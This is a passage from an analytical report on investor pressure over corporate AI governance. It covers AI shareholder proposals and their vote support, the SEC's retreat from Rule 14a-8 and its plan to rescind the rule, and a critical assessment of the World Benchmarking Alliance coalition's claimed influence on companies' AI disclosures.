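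The number of AI proposals on ballots held up in 2025, while the number of all environmental and social proposals fell sharply. Support for AI proposals also declined, though less steeply than support for environmental and social proposals overall, except where the subject was environmental. A few companies received most of the AI proposals. Of 15 AI resolutions covered in Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Proxy Voting Insights Investor Views on AI Oversight 2025* (2025), 12 were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

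Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports that shareholders filed 18 AI proposals in the first half of 2026, and that 13 reached a ballot. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% at a similar point in 2025. With so few proposals on the ballot, one or two popular ones could account for the difference. Proposals on political spending averaged 27.5% support in 2026.

Founder control also lowers average support. Majority Action looked instead at support among independent shareholders. Of the 18 AI proposals that went to a vote in the 2025 season, eight won more than 20% support from this group, and five of those won more than 30%.

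### Apple in 2024 and Palantir in 2026

A proposal at Apple's February 2024 meeting did far better than these averages. The AFL-CIO, a federation of US labour unions, asked the company to report on how it used AI and to disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple tried to leave the proposal off the ballot, arguing that it dealt with ordinary business, but the SEC's staff disagreed. Apple then urged shareholders to vote against it, saying the request was very broad and could expose its plans to competitors. The proposal allowed Apple to omit proprietary information, which answered part of that objection.

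Glass Lewis had no AI policy yet, so both advisors had to assess the request for an AI report from Apple under their general rules for social proposals. The request won 37.5% of the vote, according to *Responsible Investments Report 2024*. Apple has no controlling founder, so that is close to the true level of support among outside investors. It is also above the roughly 30% at which Glass Lewis now expects a board to respond. Norges Bank opposed Apple's board on two items that year, both over sustainability reporting, and the AI request was probably one of them.

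In June 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported every shareholder proposal at Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to governments and companies. One proposal asked for human rights due diligence and an impact assessment, according to ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026). Palantir's founders control just under half the votes through a special class of stock, so low support for a proposal there would be much weaker evidence of other investors' opinions than the same level of support at Apple.

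ThePrint presented the Palantir votes as a sign that the fund is becoming more political under pressure from the Norwegian public. The fund itself judges a proposal by whether it addresses a material gap in what the company does or discloses. A human rights request to a company that sells software to governments could plausibly pass that test, but the dispute shows why some investors prefer to avoid such votes.

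### Why proposals lose and what companies do afterwards

No environmental or social proposal won a majority at a US company in the first half of 2026, compared with five in the first half of 2025. Part of the reason is the number of votes the largest investors cast. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast 25% of the votes at a company and all vote with the board against a proposal, it needs two thirds of the remaining votes to pass.

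Mishra gives other reasons for low support: more of the proposals that reach a ballot are prescriptive or unlikely to add long-term value, companies disclose more than they used to, and some investors fear a political backlash. Excluding proposals from critics of corporate sustainability policies, which won only about 1.6% support, average support for environmental and social proposals rose slightly, from 14.3% to 15.2%, so a general collapse in support doesn't fully explain the low support for AI proposals.

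Companies sometimes make concessions anyway, often before the vote. In 2024, Norges Bank Investment Management filed proposals on emissions targets at three US energy companies. It withdrew two of them after the companies offered better disclosure or more clarity about their emissions. The third, at Kinder Morgan, went to a vote and won about 31%. Afterwards the company promised only to pay attention to climate risks.

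Supporters of shareholder proposals point to larger effects. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) cites research that associates the passing of a governance proposal with a 1.3% rise in the company's share price beyond what the market would predict. McRitchie also cites the spread of "proxy access", the right of shareholders to put their own board candidates in the company's proxy materials, from six companies to about 800. But both examples concern shareholders' rights, and the first concerns proposals that passed, so they offer little evidence of what a company does after its shareholders vote down a request for an AI report.

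A company that publishes an AI policy after a vote on an AI proposal may have done so because of a new law or a customer's demands. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Engagement effectiveness* describes the same difficulty in judging the effect of investors' private dialogue with companies, since companies also hear from regulators, customers and campaigners at the same time.

### The SEC's withdrawal

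Until late 2025, the SEC's staff informally decided disputes between companies and the shareholders who filed proposals. A company that wanted to omit a proposal could ask for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it did so. Apple asked for one in 2024, but the staff refused.

In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests until September 30, 2026. They cited limited resources and the large amount of existing guidance, according to Antweil's *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*. They continued to consider only requests to exclude proposals as improper under state law. On August 14, 2026 they stopped answering those as well, as Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) explains. A company must now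 decide for itself whether the rule lets it omit a proposal, and a filer who disagrees may have to sue.

Mishra gives figures for what happened to environmental and social proposals in the first half of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 482 | 275 |
| Withdrawn by the filer | 132 | 54 |
| Omitted by the company | 111 | 59 |
| On ballots | 239 | 162 |

Companies omitted 23% of the proposals in 2025 and 21% in 2026, so the staff's absence didn't raise the rate. SEC chair Paul Atkins made a similar point and added that filers had brought only six lawsuits, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Atkins concluded that the staff's involvement was unnecessary.

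The rate covers only proposals that someone filed, and filings fell by 43%, which weakens this argument. Mishra thinks the change pushed some filers into private negotiations, though the political climate and years of falling support probably also discouraged filing. Withdrawals fell faster than filings, perhaps because companies that expect to win a vote have less reason to make a deal.

In December 2025, an executive order directed the SEC to review Rule 14a-8, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026). On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule on the ground that it exceeds the agency's legal authority. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also argues that the rule draws the agency into questions of state law and has held back the development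 of that law. If the rule is rescinded, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether a shareholder's proposal goes on the ballot.

A second change would affect proposals that shareholders raise at a meeting but that are not on the company's ballot. Suppose a pension fund proposes a report on AI oversight this way. Most shareholders have already sent in their proxies, and the company could obtain authority to vote their shares against the proposal unless they had ticked a box to withhold that authority.

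The SEC estimates that rescinding the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the agency puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He argues that a proposal takes up about a page in a document the company sends anyway, and that shareholders can use it to warn of a risk before it causes a loss. A saving of $49,000 is negligible for the five technology companies that receive most AI proposals, but it might matter to a small company. As You Sow (2026), which represents shareholders who file proposals, condemned the plan as the end of 83 years of federal protection for investors' right to raise corporate risks.

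As of December 1, 2026, the SEC had proposed rescinding Rule 14a-8 but had not adopted a final rule. The comment period closed on November 20, and the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 proxy season. McRitchie wants Congress to press the agency to withdraw the plan, or at least to let the current rule govern proposals that shareholders have already submitted. Until the SEC adopts a final rule, investors can still use Rule 14a-8 to file AI proposals for 2027.

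## How the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition presses companies on AI

If the SEC rescinds Rule 14a-8, investors in US companies will have to rely more on private dialogue, which doesn't require getting a proposal on the ballot. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI has worked mainly through private dialogue since September 2022. Its convener is the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit in Amsterdam that rates companies on how they contribute to the UN's development goals.

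As of November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, along with 14 civil society groups, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The asset managers Boston Common Asset Management, Fidelity International, Candriam and Amundi lead the investors. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Norges Bank Investment Management are not members. The $11.3 trillion covers everything the members manage, so it is a poor guide to how many votes they hold at any technology company.

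### From benchmark to meeting

The process starts with WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which rates 200 large technology companies on what they publish. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) lists five things that researchers look for on AI:

- AI principles that apply to the whole corporate group
- a commitment to follow a regional or international AI framework
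- respect for human rights within the principles
- human rights impact assessments, which study whom an AI system could harm and how
- an account of how the company governs AI

The coalition then chooses which companies to approach. After the 2021 benchmark, WBA wrote to 130 companies that had made no commitment to ethical AI, and investors followed up with 44 of them. For the second phase, which began in February 2024, the investors said they would expand their work to all 200 companies. By late 2025 they had targeted 81 companies and approached 76.

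Each company is assigned a small group of investors, which writes to it and asks for a meeting. Members send WBA regular updates, compare notes on quarterly calls and can look up progress at each company on a shared platform, according to a case study of the coalition published by PRI, a network for responsible investment. Separate groups for chip and hardware makers, telecom operators and online platforms work out what to expect of each industry. Candriam also brought in an existing group of investors concerned with facial recognition.

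Each coalition member makes its own voting decisions, and WBA gives no voting advice. This is useful in the United States, where investors who agree to act together can count as a single holder under the SEC's ownership rules.

### What the coalition asks for

In its first phase, the coalition's only goal was to get companies to publish AI principles. Investors also asked companies how they used AI, how they took ethics into account and who was responsible for oversight.

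The coalition added three demands in its second phase. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) asks companies for strong governance and oversight of AI, evidence of how they apply their principles, and impact assessments, especially for high-risk uses.

Little of this concerns the board. The 2025 report's annex lists 23 points that investors can raise on policy, governance, impact assessment, risk management and testing. Only one mentions the board, and it reads in full "Board level responsibility and training". The other governance points describe a body that includes outside experts, answers to top executives and can veto or change AI products. A committee of managers could meet all of them. The annex doesn't cover which directors are accountable, what information they receive or how often they discuss AI. Legal & General, which is not a member of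 the coalition, does ask which directors are accountable.

The 2025 report presents SAP, the German software company, as an example of good practice, partly because its executive board is accountable for the effects of AI. But a German company's executive board consists of its top managers. Shareholders elect a separate supervisory board to oversee them.

### How companies have responded

Since 2022, 52 of the 76 companies have responded and 31 have agreed to meet. WBA counts Amazon and Alphabet among the 52, though neither went beyond a cursory acknowledgment in the second phase.

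Chip and electronics makers were the most willing to talk, with 16 of 20 engaging, compared with 15 of 20 telecom operators and ten of 17 software and platform companies. None of the three entertainment companies on the list (Netflix, Spotify and Rogers) replied.

Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging with investors in late 2025, giving them detailed information and access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. Apple and Nvidia were unresponsive or unwilling to engage.

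Some companies argued that AI ethics barely applied to them. One chip company told investors that its job was to supply efficient, powerful and reliable hardware to the companies that develop AI. This argument has some merit, and WBA accepts that the relevance of AI ethics is harder to show for companies that make equipment for chip factories. The argument is less convincing from some of the telecom and media companies that made it in the first phase, because they were advertising chatbots and personalised recommendations on their own websites.

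### What companies now publish

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) has counted AI disclosures among its 200 companies several times. Its 2024 figures come from *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024), and its January 2026 figures from *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*.

| Companies, out of 200, that disclose | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
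|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Human rights in those principles | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| AI governance structures | 19 | 41 | 24 |
| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The 2026 figures in the last two rows aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because WBA tightened its criteria. In 2023 and 2024 it looked for structures such as an ethics committee. In 2026 it looked for a fuller account of governance, and WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* results report that few companies identify who oversees AI risks. The drop from 41 to 24 therefore doesn't mean that 17 companies disbanded their committees. The zero means that no company showed evidence of a comprehensive assessment, though some had done narrower ones.

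The criteria for counting a company's principles also became stricter. According to WikiRate, an open database that hosts the results, for 2026 the principles had to be the company's own, and a statement in an annual or sustainability report no longer counted. The stricter criteria probably explain why nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025 but the total rose by only six. Even so, nine first-time publishers is far fewer than the 19 that WBA reports for the year before.

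None of these rows measures board oversight. A company could meet the governance test in 2023 or 2024 with a committee of managers that never reported to the board.

### Testing the claim of influence

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) says 19 of the 44 companies that investors contacted in the first phase (43%) published their first AI principles during it, but that figure doesn't fit WBA's own lists. It appears to come from WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), where the number of companies with principles rose by 19 across the whole benchmark, from 33 to 52. Five of those 19 were new to the benchmark. Four of them (HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic) are missing from the 2025 list of every company investors tried to engage, and the fifth, Capgemini, adopted its principles in 2021, before the coalition existed. Without those five, the count is at most 14 of 44, or 32%.

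Even a correct success rate would not show how many companies would have published principles anyway. A better test compares the companies that investors contacted with others that also lacked principles. In September 2023, 148 of the 200 companies had none, and 47 of these are on the 2025 list. That list has 77 names, although the report's text gives 76. The table below follows all 148 companies, using the company names in the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ethical AI CIC Data set as of 20 09 2024* (2024) and the nine newcomers that WBA named for 2025.

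| No principles in September 2023 | Companies | New by September 2024 | New in 2025 | Share that published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted, and responded to investors | 28 | 7 | 4 | 39% |
| Contacted, but did not respond | 19 | 3 | 2 | 26% |
| Not contacted by investors | 101 | 9 | 3 | 12% |

The counts may miss one or two newcomers, which would not change the order.

Of the 47 companies that investors contacted, 16 (34%) published principles, compared with 12% of the companies they never contacted. At the 12% rate, about six of the 47 would have published principles, so contact from investors could explain about ten of the disclosures.

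But companies that ignored the investors also published at more than twice the rate of those never contacted. The letters may have had some effect even when unanswered, or the coalition may have picked companies that were likelier to publish anyway, such as Apple, which was already facing shareholder proposals and press attention over AI. If the companies that ignored the investors are the right baseline, dialogue explains only about four extra disclosures among the 28 companies that responded. The true number could be lower, since companies that answer their investors may be more open to begin with.

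The 2025 list also doesn't show when investors first contacted each company, so some may have published their principles before then. Of the ten contacted companies that were new to the 2024 list, eight had principles that WBA dates to 2023, before the second phase began. WBA also sometimes records principles late. Those of Sonatel, a Senegalese telecom operator that investors did not contact, date from 2019 but first appear in 2024. WBA itself had written to 130 companies after the 2021 benchmark. Many companies in the bottom row had probably received one of these letters, so the table mostly tests what the investors' follow-up added.

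WBA has also relied on a comparison over time. WBA's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* reports that, among the 100 companies in its first benchmark, the number with principles rose by one between the first two editions and by 14 after the coalition formed. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and customers, employees and governments began asking companies about AI.

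Regulation and official guidance probably mattered as well. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) reports that 64% of the Japanese companies assessed had AI principles, the highest share of any country, compared with 18% in China. WBA suggests that Japan's early national guidelines may partly explain this. Investor pressure can't explain much of Japan's lead, because investors contacted only five Japanese companies, three of which had no principles in 2024.

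The most direct evidence of the coalition's influence is that some companies privately told it that investor pressure had prompted or hastened their disclosure. WBA doesn't name these companies or say how many there were, and companies have reason to flatter their shareholders. Still, the claim is plausible, especially for a company that already had a draft and needed a reason to publish it. The coalition probably sped up disclosure at a handful of companies, but its figure of 19 is too high.

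### Why the largest companies can stay silent

A company that ignores the coalition risks little. Many members could not easily sell their shares in Apple or Nvidia, because these companies make up a large part of the market indices that investors use to judge a fund's performance. Members might next file a shareholder proposal, but AI proposals now win little support, and founders control the vote at Alphabet and Meta.

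The letters also tend to go to a company's investor relations staff, who can introduce investors to the people who run AI policy or keep investors away from them.

Companies that are willing to talk to the coalition don't always disclose more than those that stay silent. Alphabet has been silent, but it has had AI principles since 2018 and publishes its framework for assessing AI risks. ASML and TSMC, two companies central to making advanced chips, have been open to dialogue but had published no AI principles by January 2026.

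For companies that don't engage, the coalition proposes formal dialogue with the board, public naming of those that fail to respond, and shareholder proposals where a very influential company is secretive and there is clear evidence of risk or harm. WBA moved to public naming in December 2025, when it published each company's record.

The proposals do not include voting against directors, though any coalition member can do so on its own. The coalition also reserves dialogue with the board for difficult cases, so most of its ordinary conversations are presumably with managers.

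### Why published principles are weak evidence of practice

Companies can write AI principles with little effort, and the principles rarely commit them to anything an outsider could check. In its 2024 data, WBA counted Amazon as having AI principles because the company had a standalone document on responsible AI. But WBA found no clear commitment to the principles, no reference to human rights, no oversight committee, no explanation of how Amazon applied them and no human rights impact assessment. Amazon may do more in private, but investors can't tell from its principles alone.

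The documents can also omit difficult subjects. In its July 2026 brief comparing countries, WBA found that only 26 of the 200 companies mentioned workers or employment in connection with AI. Only one, Deutsche Telekom, said explicitly that AI might displace jobs.

A company's lack of AI principles can also give a misleading picture of its work on responsible AI. In 2023 Spotify had no such principles, but it had published research on responsible AI and lessons from assessing the effects of its own algorithms. It also had an unpublished internal policy on algorithms.

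Better evidence would show what a company did when its principles conflicted with a product. SAP told investors that it had put about 1,500 AI cases through ethics reviews in recent years and that it rejects projects that fail. The number of rejections would be a clearer sign of how strict the reviews are.

WBA considers only one published human rights assessment close to its standard. Microsoft commissioned it from outside experts after shareholders objected that government agencies were using the company's technology to violate people's rights. Those shareholders had asked about particular products and customers, and such questions are harder to answer with a statement of values.
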